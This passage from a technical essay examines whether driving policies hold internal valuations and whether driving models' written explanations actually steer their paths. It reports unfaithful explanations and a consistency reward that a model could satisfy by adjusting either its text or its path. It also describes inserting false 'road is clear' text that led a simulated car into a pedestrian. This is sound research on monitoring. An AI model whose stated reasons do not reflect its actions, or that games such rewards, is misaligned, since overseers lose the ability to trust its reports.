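The sample is also biased, because the team chose drives that ended in a crash. If the signal appears equally late when the car brakes in time, lateness doesn't explain the crashes. Comparing these drives with near misses would help settle this.

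In another test, the team removed other vehicles at random from 10,000 scenes. When they removed all the other vehicles, the policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their destination, even though an emptier road should be easier to drive on. In one example without other vehicles, the cloned car crashed, and the path decoded from its network's activity no longer led to the destination. With the other vehicles present, the car crashed later, and the decoded path still led there.

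The team suspects that the policies depend on the presence of traffic for something other than avoiding it. The recordings contain few scenes with only one car, so an empty road is also unfamiliar. More training data reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Roelofs and colleagues suspected something similar when predicted paths stopped following the road after they deleted irrelevant vehicles.

### Changing a prediction to see whether the plan follows

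To test whether the plan depends on the predictions, Jeon and colleagues edited the network's activity directly. Let $g_o$ be the 128 numbers that represent another vehicle in an early layer, and let $w_l^s$ be the probe's weights for the grid cell $l$ at future time $s$. Adding those weights to the activity makes it look to the probe as if the vehicle will be in that cell:

$$g'_o = g_o + \frac{\alpha}{|S|}\sum_{s} w_l^s$$

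Here $|S|$ is the number of future times and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The rest of the network then runs as usual, and a second probe reads the car's own path from a later layer.

The team did this in two kinds of case. In some, they altered a prediction, typically so that another vehicle would get in the car's way. In others, they corrected a prediction the network had got wrong. The table gives the number of cases in which the decoded plan changed as intended.

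| Model | Altered prediction | Corrected prediction | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reinforcement-learned policy | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

The plan often follows the prediction in both cloned and reinforcement-learned models, but the cloned policy's successes were uneven. When its predictions were altered, its plan changed route in 20 of the 23 cases where it should have and slowed down in four of five, but sped up in only four of 15. The coarse grid may have hidden some of the speed increases, since a car that drives 2 metres a second faster for four seconds gains only 8 metres and may stay in the same cell. But the reinforcement-learned policy sped up in 11 of 16 cases on the same grid. A network that compared outcomes should speed up whenever that is the best option, so the cloned policy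 looks more like a collection of separate responses, some better learned than others.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the team also used a probe to measure the result. They changed the activity and decoded the new plan from it, but didn't let the car drive on the altered prediction, so an edit might move the decoded plan without changing the steering. The team also tried random edits in a few illustrated examples. These sometimes left the plan unchanged and sometimes sent it in the wrong direction, but the paper doesn't give a success rate for random edits to compare with the 36 out of 59.

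### Is a warning signal a valuation?

Researchers can also probe for information about how well the drive is going. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) attached linear probes to three learned planners, including UniAD and VAD, as they drove in the CARLA simulator. They labelled each moment by whether a collision, a traffic violation or a departure from the route followed within two seconds. On new routes, the probes scored a moment before a failure higher than a safe moment 83–87% of the time, depending on the planner. With a threshold that allowed false alarms at no more than 5% of safe moments, the probes gave advance warning of 50–73% of failures.

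A probe output that rises as things go wrong may predict failure without being a valuation of it. A driver who wanted to crash could use the same signal. The researchers decided what counted as a failure, and the probe found whatever network activity went with it. That activity could represent only high speed close to a junction, even if nothing in the planner marks this as bad.

The information came largely from the planner's representation of the car itself, which includes the car's intended path. When the team removed that representation from the probe's input for one planner, the share of failures the probe warned of fell from 68% to 41%. The signal is therefore best described as a prediction about the car's own near future. Liang and colleagues don't claim more than that, and they note that identifying causes would require interventions.

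### Suppressing features in a planner trained on rules

A linear probe finds only what researchers thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the activity $x$ as a combination of features:

$$x \approx Dz$$

Each column of $D$ is one feature's pattern of activity, and $z$ lists how strongly each feature is present. Training makes the reconstruction as accurate as possible while limiting how many features can be active at once. Researchers then try to name each feature by looking at the scenes in which it is strongest. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the features as linear probes without known labels. To test what a feature does, researchers change its strength, reconstruct the activity and run the rest of the planner on the result.

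In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) applied this method to GTRS and iPad, two planners that score many candidate paths and choose the best. In GTRS, one feature lowered several parts of the score, and two others were closely correlated with it. The researchers set all three to zero and evaluated the planner on NAVSIM.

| Measure (higher is better) | Autoencoder inserted | Three features suppressed |
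|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

Inserting the autoencoder had already lowered the planner's score, because the reconstruction isn't perfect. The original planner scored 0.524, so the gain over it was 0.069 rather than 0.096. Some of that gain may not depend on these particular features. A larger autoencoder raised the score to 0.552 with nothing suppressed, so disturbing the activity can help by itself. Suppressing three random features would be a useful comparison.

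The planner became safer but made less progress, much as a conventional planner does when an engineer lowers the weight on progress. One would expect this from changing how a planner values outcomes, but this planner didn't learn those values by copying people. Motzkus and Bernhard explain that both planners learn to predict a score that the benchmark calculates from rules. GTRS has separate outputs for collisions, the drivable area, traffic lights and progress. The training therefore partly included a written objective, and the researchers were adjusting a learned copy of it.

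The copy does differ from the original. Features that respond to a car ahead affected all of GTRS's outputs, including the one for obeying traffic lights. The written rule concerns the light itself, but in the recordings there is often a junction or light nearby when a car is close in front. Causal confusion can therefore affect how a system values its options as well as how it steers.

But the same features had a much stronger influence on the collision outputs for candidate paths that would probably hit the car ahead. A valuation should work this way, with the car ahead counting against the paths that run into it and mattering less for the others.

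### A score learned from human driving alone

Gagvani and colleagues built a planner that scores paths without using driving rules. It proposes 50 paths, and a scorer estimates each path's average distance from the one a human driver would take. The planner then chooses the path with the lowest estimate.

This planner estimates its own imitation error each time it plans and acts on the estimate, whereas NVIDIA's 2016 car couldn't compute its training loss on the road. The planner has a valuation, which favours driving similar to that of the recorded drivers.

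This can lead to different driving from a policy that reproduces how often people took each action. Suppose 70% of drivers wait behind the van and 30% pass, and the two paths are 10 metres apart on average. A perfect scorer estimates $0.3 \times 10 = 3$ metres for waiting and 7 metres for passing. If those are the only two proposals, the planner always waits. Like the cloning loss, the score has no separate penalty for hitting the van.

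On average, the path the real scorer chose was only about the 17th closest of the 50 to what the human did. The team trained a small extra network to correct the scores using features from a sparse autoencoder, and this reduced the planner's average error by 3.4%. So the features contained some information relevant to choosing a path that the scorer had not fully used.

The autoencoder had 384 features, with at most 24 active at a time. Many fell into four groups that tended to be active together, corresponding to slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. The most active group identified the route command with 98.3% accuracy. This accuracy is less impressive because the planner receives the route command and the car's recent motion as inputs. When the team recombined images, commands and motion histories, about two-thirds of the variation in the features came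 from the command and motion alone.

The team also steered the planner by strengthening one feature at a time. The most effective braking feature made the car brake harder in all 64 scenes tested, by about 0.7 standard deviations on average. They then tested whether features that respond to a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian in an edited image also cause braking. The two effects had the same direction in 61% of cases, and their correlation was 0.17, which accounts for only about 3% of the variation. All the tests were open-loop.

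Steering a feature in this planner affects both the paths it proposes and the scores it gives them. If this makes the car brake harder, the planner may have chosen a slower path from the same proposals, or all its proposals may have become slower. Only the first would be a change in valuation. The team could tell these cases apart by keeping the 50 paths fixed and changing only the activity that goes into the scorer.

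### Internal planning in a game-playing agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Bush, Chung and colleagues, provides the best evidence of planning inside a network. It studies an agent that plays Sokoban, pushing four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid, where a bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Unlike a cloned driver, the agent learned from an explicit reward, across 250 million moves.

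The team trained linear probes on the network's activity for each square to predict whether the agent would step onto that square again, and from which direction. Other probes predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. Together, the predictions for all the squares formed a connected plan. When the team made the agent stand still for five moves at the start of a puzzle, the decoded plan became more accurate, as it should if the network was still computing it.

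They then added the probes' weights to the activity, the technique Jeon and colleagues later borrowed. In puzzles with a short route and a long one, they tested whether this edit would make the agent take the long one.

| Edit to the final layer | Probe's weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent walk the long way | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Make it push a box the long way | 80.6% | 4.1% |

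This is stronger evidence than anyone has for a cloned driver, because the agent actually took the other route. The 27.8% also shows that a meaningless edit can have the intended effect surprisingly often, so a rate of around 60% is hard to interpret without a random comparison.

Even so, the evidence that the agent evaluates plans is indirect. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it evaluates plans by their predicted consequences. Their evidence for this evaluation is a set of examples in which the decoded plan starts with a tempting route that won't work and then changes to a longer one that does. The probes decode both routes but not a score for either.

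Training by cloning also does less to encourage such a system. The Sokoban agent's reward depended on results many moves later, so looking ahead helped, whereas a cloned network can often match the recorded action just by recognising the situation.

### An experiment that would show a valuation

A suitable test needs a cloned policy that outputs its actions directly, with no built-in scorer and no training on rule-based scores. Researchers could run a simulator many times from the same moment, varying how much room the car leaves when it passes a van. They could then ask people which outcomes are better and train a probe to predict their judgments from the network's activity just before the car is alongside the van.

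The two groups of drives would have to match in speed, road layout and time since the start, or the probe could succeed by detecting a difference in one of those instead. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026), a study of robot-control models, uses this kind of control by comparing cases from the same task at the same timestep. It also uses the probe's output to choose between possible actions. If choosing actions this way improved a car's driving, the network's activity would contain useful information about outcomes, but the network itself might still not use it.

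The decisive step would be to edit the activity along the direction the probe found and let the car drive. If the car then keeps further from the van, the edit might have changed the network's prediction of where the van is, its plan, or the importance it gives to clearance. The researchers could distinguish these by repeating the edit in scenes with free space in different places, and by using a separate probe to read the van's position from the network's activity.

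| What the edit changed | Room on the left | Room on the right | No room | Decoded position of the van |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction: the van is closer | Moves left | Moves right | Waits | Changes |
| Plan: move left | Moves left | Moves left | Moves left | Same |
| Valuation: clearance matters more | Moves left | Moves right | Waits | Same |

A valuation should also apply to obstacles that the probe never saw in training, such as a cyclist or a skip. Reversing the edit should make the car take narrower gaps to make progress. Random edits of the same size should have none of these effects.

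If the experiment succeeded, the researchers would still have to find out what the valuation measures. The network might score paths by how safe they are or, like Gagvani and colleagues' planner, by how closely they resemble human driving. Stop signs would help to distinguish the two, provided the training data still included drivers who roll through them. A full stop should score higher than a rolling one if the scores measure safety, and lower if they measure similarity to human driving.

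### What a null result would mean

If the researchers found no such direction, they should run the same procedure on GTRS or on Gagvani and colleagues' planner, both of which contain a score by design, before drawing a conclusion. If the procedure missed that score, the null result on the cloned policy would mean very little. If it found the score, the null result would be good evidence that the cloned policy doesn't choose between outcomes using a single, easily readable score for clearance.

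A negative result from a linear probe would not rule out every kind of valuation. The probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, and the researchers might have looked in the wrong layer or at the wrong outcomes. Searching with a sparse autoencoder wouldn't rule out every kind either, because its features aren't guaranteed to be a complete list, as *Steering LLMs?* points out.

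There is also a theoretical reason to keep probing for a value function. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) shows that for some kinds of problem, an expert's value function, which gives the total reward to expect from each situation and action, is much easier to represent than the expert's policy. A network with limited capacity might therefore do better to learn the values and work out the actions from them. But the result doesn't show that training on recordings would lead a network to do this.

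A null result would affect how engineers fix the car's faults, but it wouldn't mean the car is unsafe, since a large enough collection of good responses can drive well without comparing options. If a single clearance score governs how the car passes everything, retraining it to leave more room around vans should also make it leave more room around cyclists. Without a shared score, engineers couldn't count on that and would have to check each kind of obstacle separately.

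## Can a driving model's own explanation be taken as its goal?

Some driving models produce written explanations of their driving, which could spare engineers the search for a goal in the network's internal activity. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and outputs a planned path, along with text about the scene and its intended manoeuvre. Manalu and colleagues quote a sentence from NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 that begins "Nudge right due to the stopped truck". Such a sentence seems to provide a readable statement of the model's aim, which other cloned policies lack.

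NVIDIA says the text from the newest version of its driving model, Alpamayo 2 Super, explains the reasoning behind the car's decision. But a sentence can describe a truck on the road correctly and still have no influence on the car's path, just as a passenger can correctly explain why the driver swerved without having caused the swerve.

### How Alpamayo produces a sentence and a path

NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) describes the Alpamayo family as a set of open models with a simulator and labelling tools. The models use two networks. A language model that can process images receives the camera views and the car's recent motion, and writes a short "chain of causation" that links a driving decision to its causes. A smaller network, the action expert, then generates the path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert can access everything the language model has stored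 about the images, the motion and the text. It can use the text, but it can also plan directly from the images.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on an earlier version, describes how the action expert learns. A path consists of 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, a tenth of a second apart. In training, engineers mix the recorded driver's values $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$a_t = t\,a + (1-t)\,\epsilon$$

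The network learns to predict $a - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the recorded driving. On the road, it starts from pure noise and takes about ten steps in the direction it predicts. If the noise for one acceleration value is 1 and the human's value was −2, the correct direction is −3, and ten steps of −0.3 lead from 1 to −2.

The network is still trained by imitation, and the loss doesn't penalise it for ignoring the text. The text adds nothing when the images and recent motion are enough to predict the driver's path, but it can help when several manoeuvres are reasonable, because the training text indicates which one the driver chose.

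### Where the reasons come from

The recordings don't include the drivers' reasons, so NVIDIA had to add them. Annotators pick a moment about half a second before the driver changes speed or direction. They look for causes in the two seconds before that moment, then watch the next six seconds to see what the driver did. This order is meant to keep them from citing something the driver couldn't yet have seen. They choose the driver's decision from a fixed list, with options such as yielding or moving over within the lane, and write a sentence linking it to its causes. People wrote or checked roughly a tenth of the labels for the data set's 700,000 video segments, and models such as GPT-5 produced the rest.

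The labels are therefore an observer's account of a driver's reasons, written after seeing what the driver did. In Dennett's terms, they ascribe a goal from outside. A model trained on them learns to give the explanation a good observer would give, which is different from reporting what produced its own path.

Scores for explanation quality have the same limitation. NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433 on a benchmark that compares explanations with labels, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.502. GPT-5.5 is a general-purpose model that played no part in planning Alpamayo's path, so a high score can't show that an explanation accurately describes how a car chose its path.

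Learning to write reasons seems to improve the driving. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, the car left the road in 11% of runs with *Alpamayo-R1*, compared with 17% for a version trained on the same recordings without the text. But the benefit may come from what the network learned during training rather than from the sentence it writes while driving. Producing that sentence takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds the system needs for each plan, so most of that time would be wasted if the text had no influence.

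### Rewarding agreement

With imitation alone, the text and the path often disagreed, so NVIDIA added reinforcement learning with several rewards. For the reasoning reward, another AI model grades the text from 0 to 5 against the label. For the consistency reward, a program translates the path into simple manoeuvres and compares them with the behaviour described in the text. This reward is 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 otherwise, including when the program can't interpret the text. Another reward is based on the path itself, including any collisions.

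The table shows the results for a small version of the model with half a billion parameters.

| Training | Grade for the text | Agreement of text and path | Distance from the human's path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reasoning reward added | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Consistency reward also added | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Safety reward also added | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

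Rewarding the model for good explanations led it to describe the human driver's actions more accurately but its own upcoming actions less accurately. A reward for consistency between the explanations and the model's actions reversed that decline without lowering the explanations' grade.

However, the consistency check compares only manoeuvres. If the car moves right, "nudge right due to the truck" and "nudge right due to the cyclist" earn the same consistency score. The grader checks the reason only against the label. No part of the reward measures whether the truck influenced the path, and the model can raise its consistency score by changing either the text to fit the path or the path to fit the text.

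### Changing the text

Testing whether a model's explanation influences its path requires changing the explanation's text. According to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that reason in words, removing a critical object from a faithful model's text should change the path in a predictable way, but altering irrelevant words should not change it.

Manalu and colleagues ran this test on four models. They kept the images fixed, replaced the model's text with an edited version, and measured how far the path moved. Because a model might react to any change of wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. If $D$ is the average distance between two paths, the effect of an edit is

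$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{edited}}, a_{\text{own}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrased}}, a_{\text{own}})$$

where $a_{\text{own}}$ is the path the model plans with its own text. The table gives this effect for two edits, with the effect of blanking the cameras for comparison. ORION's figures come from a different set of recordings.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision in the text changed | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
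| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA and ORION need some text in the usual place, but its meaning matters less. In Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, deleting the text moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did, while a contradictory decision moved the path by 0.64 metres. The text can influence the path, but the model seems to reach much the same plan without it.

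Manalu and colleagues emphasise that even this largest effect is only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a harsh standard, because a car obeying a new instruction to pass a truck on the other side might need to move only a metre or so. They also measured only how far the path moved, not whether it moved as the new text required.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) tested whether inserted text changes a model's driving in the direction the text implies. They inserted text into Alpamayo-1.5 as it drove along an empty road in the CARLA simulator. Text about a car ahead shortened the distance the model planned to travel in the next two seconds by 0.39 metres on average, and text calling for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When they kept inserting the sentence about a car, the effects added up, and after 5.9 seconds the simulated car had travelled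 20 metres less than usual. The same edits had effects three to five times weaker on Alpamayo-R1.

The simulator probably exaggerates these effects because Alpamayo was trained on data from real roads, and Nguyen and colleagues expect it to rely more on the text when images are unfamiliar. They treat the effect sizes as upper limits but consider the direction of the effects reliable.

They also found that ORION's text influences its path for reasons other than the text's meaning. Inserting a text that had accompanied braking at other moments shortened the planned distance by 0.44 metres. Inserting the same words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres.

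### Agreement without influence

ORION's text matched its changes in speed at least 74% of the time in every type of scene Nguyen and colleagues tested, and often more than 90%. Since the meaning of the text had little effect on the path, they conclude that the two agree because both depend on the same images. A developer who measured only this agreement would have rated ORION's explanations above Alpamayo-1.5's.

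Manalu and colleagues found a similar contrast for steering. When AutoVLA's text mentioned going left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 cases. Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in 71 of 155 cases, slightly worse than chance. The comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo, whose vocabulary includes terms for small shifts around an obstacle, after which the car returns to its line. On a road that curves left, a car could move right around a truck and still finish to the left of where it started. Even so, the typical end point differed by only a centimetre between "left" and "right", so the words were almost useless for predicting where the car would finish.

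The design of *Alpamayo-R1* suggests one possible reason a model's explanation might not match what the car does. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, which has its own coded version of the path for training. The car follows a path produced by the action expert, and training blocks the action expert's errors from changing the language model. Agreement between the explanation and the language model's version of the path may therefore not carry over fully to the path the car follows.

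### Changing the scene

Editing the explanation shows whether it can change the path, but not whether the reason it gives is the real one. To test the reason, Manalu and colleagues used their object-removal test and compared both the explanation and the path before and after the removal. If the model moved right because of the truck, removing the truck should change both.

Across the edited scenes, which covered 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5 alone, the new text never treated the missing object as still present. But the planned path sometimes didn't carry out the manoeuvre described in the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 revised its sentence after the object disappeared but planned almost the same path as before. Manalu and colleagues don't report how common such cases were. Yang and colleagues found something similar in their pedestrian tests, where removing the person hardly changed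 Alpamayo-1.5's plan.

In those cases the sentence described the scene correctly but did not explain the driving. An engineer who relied on it would conclude that the car had been avoiding the object, when the object barely affected the car's path.

### CausalDriveBench

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models can identify causes at all. They sorted the objects in 850 recorded nuScenes scenes by their effect on the car. An active object, such as a green light the car is driving through, is one whose removal would have changed the car's speed or direction. A dormant object, such as a pedestrian beside a crossing, has no effect yet but could have one within half a second. A distractor, such as a van parked out of the way, has no plausible effect.

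A language model drafted these labels, and human reviewers corrected them in 46% of the scenes. The team used the labels to produce 7,285 questions, most of them yes-or-no. In a later check of 365 questions, three had wrong answers. The team also built 1,000 reference paths for altered scenes, such as ones where the light is red instead of green. These paths are synthetic because nobody can know what the recorded driver would have done.

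The test covered ten driving models and three general-purpose ones. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Correct answers | Path error, real scene | Path error, altered scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 (general-purpose) | 70.6% | 1.79 m | 3.46 m |
| ImpromptuVLA | 69.3% | 1.27 m | 5.69 m |
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 0.68 m | 2.90 m |
| WiseAD | 39.4% | 2.91 m | 1.97 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 36.9% | 1.31 m | 2.70 m |

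Random guessing would score 45.8%. Four models scored lower, including Alpamayo-1.5, though any answer the scoring program couldn't read was counted as wrong. Across all 13 models, the correlation between correct answers and path accuracy in the real scene was close to zero, so a model can be good at planning paths or at identifying their causes without being good at both. But comparing models doesn't show whether any one model's answers and paths are connected.

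The results for altered scenes need particular care because only the question described the change, while the camera images still showed the original scene. A model that kept driving because the images showed a green light would lose points for ignoring the premise, but on a real road we would want it to rely on its cameras.

Chembu and colleagues also replaced the reasoning text in a single scene with five incompatible versions, including an emergency stop and turns in both directions. None of them changed Alpamayo-1.5's path, even with the cameras masked. This conflicts with the other two studies, which found clear effects in many more situations. The result shows that the text doesn't always affect the path, but a single scene is weak evidence that it never does.

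The benchmark results give another reason to doubt consistency training. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 percentage points below Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose relative of the language model it is built on. OpenREAD, whose training rewarded correct answers separately from good paths, scored only 2.3 points below its own base model. Chembu and colleagues suspect that rewarding agreement ties a model's reasoning to the paths it usually drives, so that it reasons poorly about unusual ones. This remains a hypothesis because it is based on three models, and they didn't retrain any of them with a different reward.

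### When the explanation does steer the car

The best evidence for training on consistency is the difference between the two Alpamayo versions. Both editing studies found that the explanation's meaning had more influence in Alpamayo-1.5, which received reinforcement learning, than in the released version of Alpamayo-R1, which did not. The newer model also had more data and a stronger language model, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

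Text that affects the driving is worth checking. A monitor could compare it with the objects that a separate detector finds, and an arbitration layer like NVIDIA's could switch to another planner's path if the two conflict. But errors in the text can also affect the steering. Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb and repeatedly inserted the false statement that the road was clear into Alpamayo-1.5's text. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it had always stopped when the model used its own text. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. ORION's looser connection between text and driving would protect it from some of these errors, but it also makes its explanations uninformative.

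Even a sentence that steers the car explains only one decision, while a goal has to cover many. "Wait for the oncoming car" doesn't specify how large a gap would have been enough to pass the van, or how long a delay the car would accept for more safety. An engineer could find out by moving the oncoming car further away in steps and noting where the text changes from waiting to passing. If the path changes at the same point, and swapping the two sentences near that point swaps the manoeuvres, the text is a usable record of the decision. The distance at which the change occurs would then reflect the trade-off between safety and delay, which the engineer has to measure because no sentence states it.

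## Can an objective that nobody wrote down drift?

Suppose a driving policy waits behind a van whenever an oncoming car is within 60 metres, and after a software update it waits only if the car is within 50 metres. The policy now drives differently from the old release, but its behaviour may be closer to that of the recorded drivers or, if passengers had complained about the waiting, to what the operator wants. Drift is a change measured against a stated reference point, so without one, the claim that a car's objective has drifted can't be right or wrong.

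### What moves, and what stays put

The table shows how four events affect the candidate meanings of "objective".

| Event | Training loss | Intended goal | Implied reward | Goal inside the network, if any | Goal an observer ascribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The roads change but the weights don't | Same | Same | Same in familiar situations | Same | May change |
| Developers retrain on new recordings | Same formula, new examples | Same | Changes if the policy does | May change | May change |
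| Developers fine-tune on a reward | Extended or replaced | Usually the same | Changes if the policy does | May change | May change |
| The operator wants something different | Same | Changes | Same | Same | Same |

A policy with fixed weights can drive very differently in new surroundings. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested driving policies on 269 junction turns in three simulators built from recordings of real roads. One policy passed 68% of the turns in one simulator and 9% in another. Another policy passed half as many turns after the team replaced the program that steers the car along the planned path. Someone who saw only the good results might say that these policies aim to follow their route. The failures count against that description, even though the networks have not changed.

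Retraining can change a policy unintentionally, as Li and colleagues found when they varied only the random seed. Fine-tuning on a reward deliberately changes what training optimises, but the intended goal usually stays the same, because the developers already wanted the car to avoid collisions.

A policy that stays the same can become unsatisfactory if the operator's wishes change. For example, a taxi company that moves into a busier city may decide that its cars wait too long. Retraining the policy to wait less would better meet the company's new goal, even though the cars would behave less like the old release.

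An implied reward is a poor measure of drift, because two analysts could report different rewards for a policy that hasn't changed. Comparing the driving directly is safer.

### Comparing two releases

One method is to give both releases the same situations and compare the probabilities they assign to each action. A standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over situations $s$:

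$$D = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero if the two releases behave identically. If the old release waits behind the van 70% of the time, the divergence in that situation is 0.023 when the new one waits 60% of the time and 0.026 when it waits 80% of the time. The divergence therefore measures the size of a change but is little help in telling whether the car has become bolder or more cautious.

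Averaging can also hide a dangerous change in a rare situation. Suppose an update makes a policy stop for school buses 50% of the time instead of 99%, and school buses appear in one in 10,000 situations. This adds 0.00016 to the average divergence. An update that made the policy wait 69% of the time instead of 70% in every situation would add more, 0.00024.

Engineers can find such changes by running both releases on a fixed set of scenarios, each with a clear standard for passing. Suppose there are 1,000 scenarios. After the update, 12 that the old release passed now fail, and 4 that it failed now pass. The other 984 have the same result as before, so they provide no evidence about which release is better. If the update had made no difference overall, each of the 16 changed results would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least this uneven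 is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{16}{k}\frac{1}{2^{16}} = \frac{5034}{65536} \approx 0.08$$

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the engineers would report no significant change, even though the update may break three scenarios for every one it fixes. If it does so at the rates in this example, a test of 1,000 scenarios would fail to detect the loss more than half the time. With 2,000 scenarios and the same proportions, the counts would be 24 broken and 8 fixed, and $p$ would be 0.007.

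The overall pass rate is even less informative. It wouldn't change if 12 scenarios newly failed and 12 newly passed, even if all 12 failures involved school buses. Engineers therefore need to look at which scenarios changed as well as how many.

Some results also change by chance. In one of the simulators, Gao and colleagues ran each turn from eight slightly different starting positions. For most policies, whether the policy passed depended on the starting position in 23–41% of the turns. Running the old release twice, with small variations in the start, would show how many results change without any update.

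### An update that changed the cue

Gao and colleagues' policy shows how a successful fix can cause new failures. They started with comma.ai's open-source lane-keeping model and trained it to turn at junctions. It still failed many turns after small errors in heading, so they pushed the car off its line in simulation and trained the policy on the recoveries. They also trained a control version for the same length of time without the new examples.

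The repaired policy recovered from 23 of 27 pushes, compared with 14 for the control. But in another simulator, where nobody pushed the car, its pass rate on turns was 17 percentage points lower than the control's. The repaired policy had come to rely more on the route it received as input. Shifting the route 1.75 metres sideways moved the policy's planned path by 38% of that distance, about twice as far as the control's.

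The third simulator supplies a route that can lie metres away from the lane at corners. The repaired policy still managed only 2 of 12 turns there that the original policy had driven cleanly. When the team supplied an accurate route, the repaired policy managed 11. The developers had wanted better recovery from errors, but the training examples also taught the policy to rely more on the route.

They then trained versions with deliberately inaccurate routes. Two of these passed 8 and 9 percentage points more turns in the third simulator than the policies they started from. But most of the gain also appeared in a control trained for just as long with no new examples. The improvement therefore came mainly from longer training, which a comparison of only the old and new releases would not have shown.

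### Adding a reward to imitation

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a study from Waymo and Google, combined imitation with a reward on a large scale. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and trained a policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

The left-hand term is the total discounted reward in simulated driving. The right-hand term is the usual cloning objective, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

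The reward covered only collisions and leaving the road. If the car came within a metre of another vehicle, it received a penalty equal to the shortfall in metres. Passing the parked van with 20 centimetres to spare would bring a penalty of 0.8 at that moment, while a gap of a metre or more would bring none. A similar penalty applied near the edge of the road. The human examples still mostly determined whether the car left one metre or two, and whether it passed at all.

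The table compares four policies trained on the hardest 10% of the recordings. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Reward and imitation | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

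The combined policy had 38% fewer failures than closed-loop imitation in the hardest scenes, but it did slightly worse across all scenes and made less progress along its route. The policy trained only on the reward swerved and accelerated abruptly. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress got the car much further without a major loss of safety, while a large one made the driving more dangerous.

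The kinds of failure changed too. In a small sample, the combined policy had half as many clipping collisions as closed-loop imitation and a quarter as many departures from the road. But it collided seven times after straying into another lane, compared with none for closed-loop imitation, and other vehicles hit it 15 times instead of six. The reward included no rule about lanes. Some of the other collisions may be artifacts of the simulator, because the surrounding vehicles only replayed their recordings.

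### How far a reward can move a policy

Many developers now train a policy by imitation and then fine-tune it on a reward. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that most such methods combine several kinds of reward, including rule-based scores and the judgments of learned critics. The rewards reflect different priorities. According to *DriveDPO* (2025), the TrajHF method fine-tunes towards human driving style without explicitly considering safety, whereas DriveDPO favours safer paths. *AXE* (2026) describes a reward that multiplies progress along the route by alignment with the lane and then subtracts penalties, and a collision ends the drive.

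To limit drift during fine-tuning, developers can penalise divergence from the original policy. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) does this for a driving model trained on situations in which a human had to take over. For a single decision with reward $r(a)$ and a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best policy has the form

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original policy and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original policy passes the van 30% of the time, and the reward for passing is 0.5 higher than for waiting. With $\lambda = 5$, the new policy passes 32% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it passes 54% of the time. Taking logarithms shows that the simplest implied reward of the new policy is that of the old one plus $r/\lambda$ and a constant. Fine-tuning has added a written part to the objective without making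 the inherited part any clearer.

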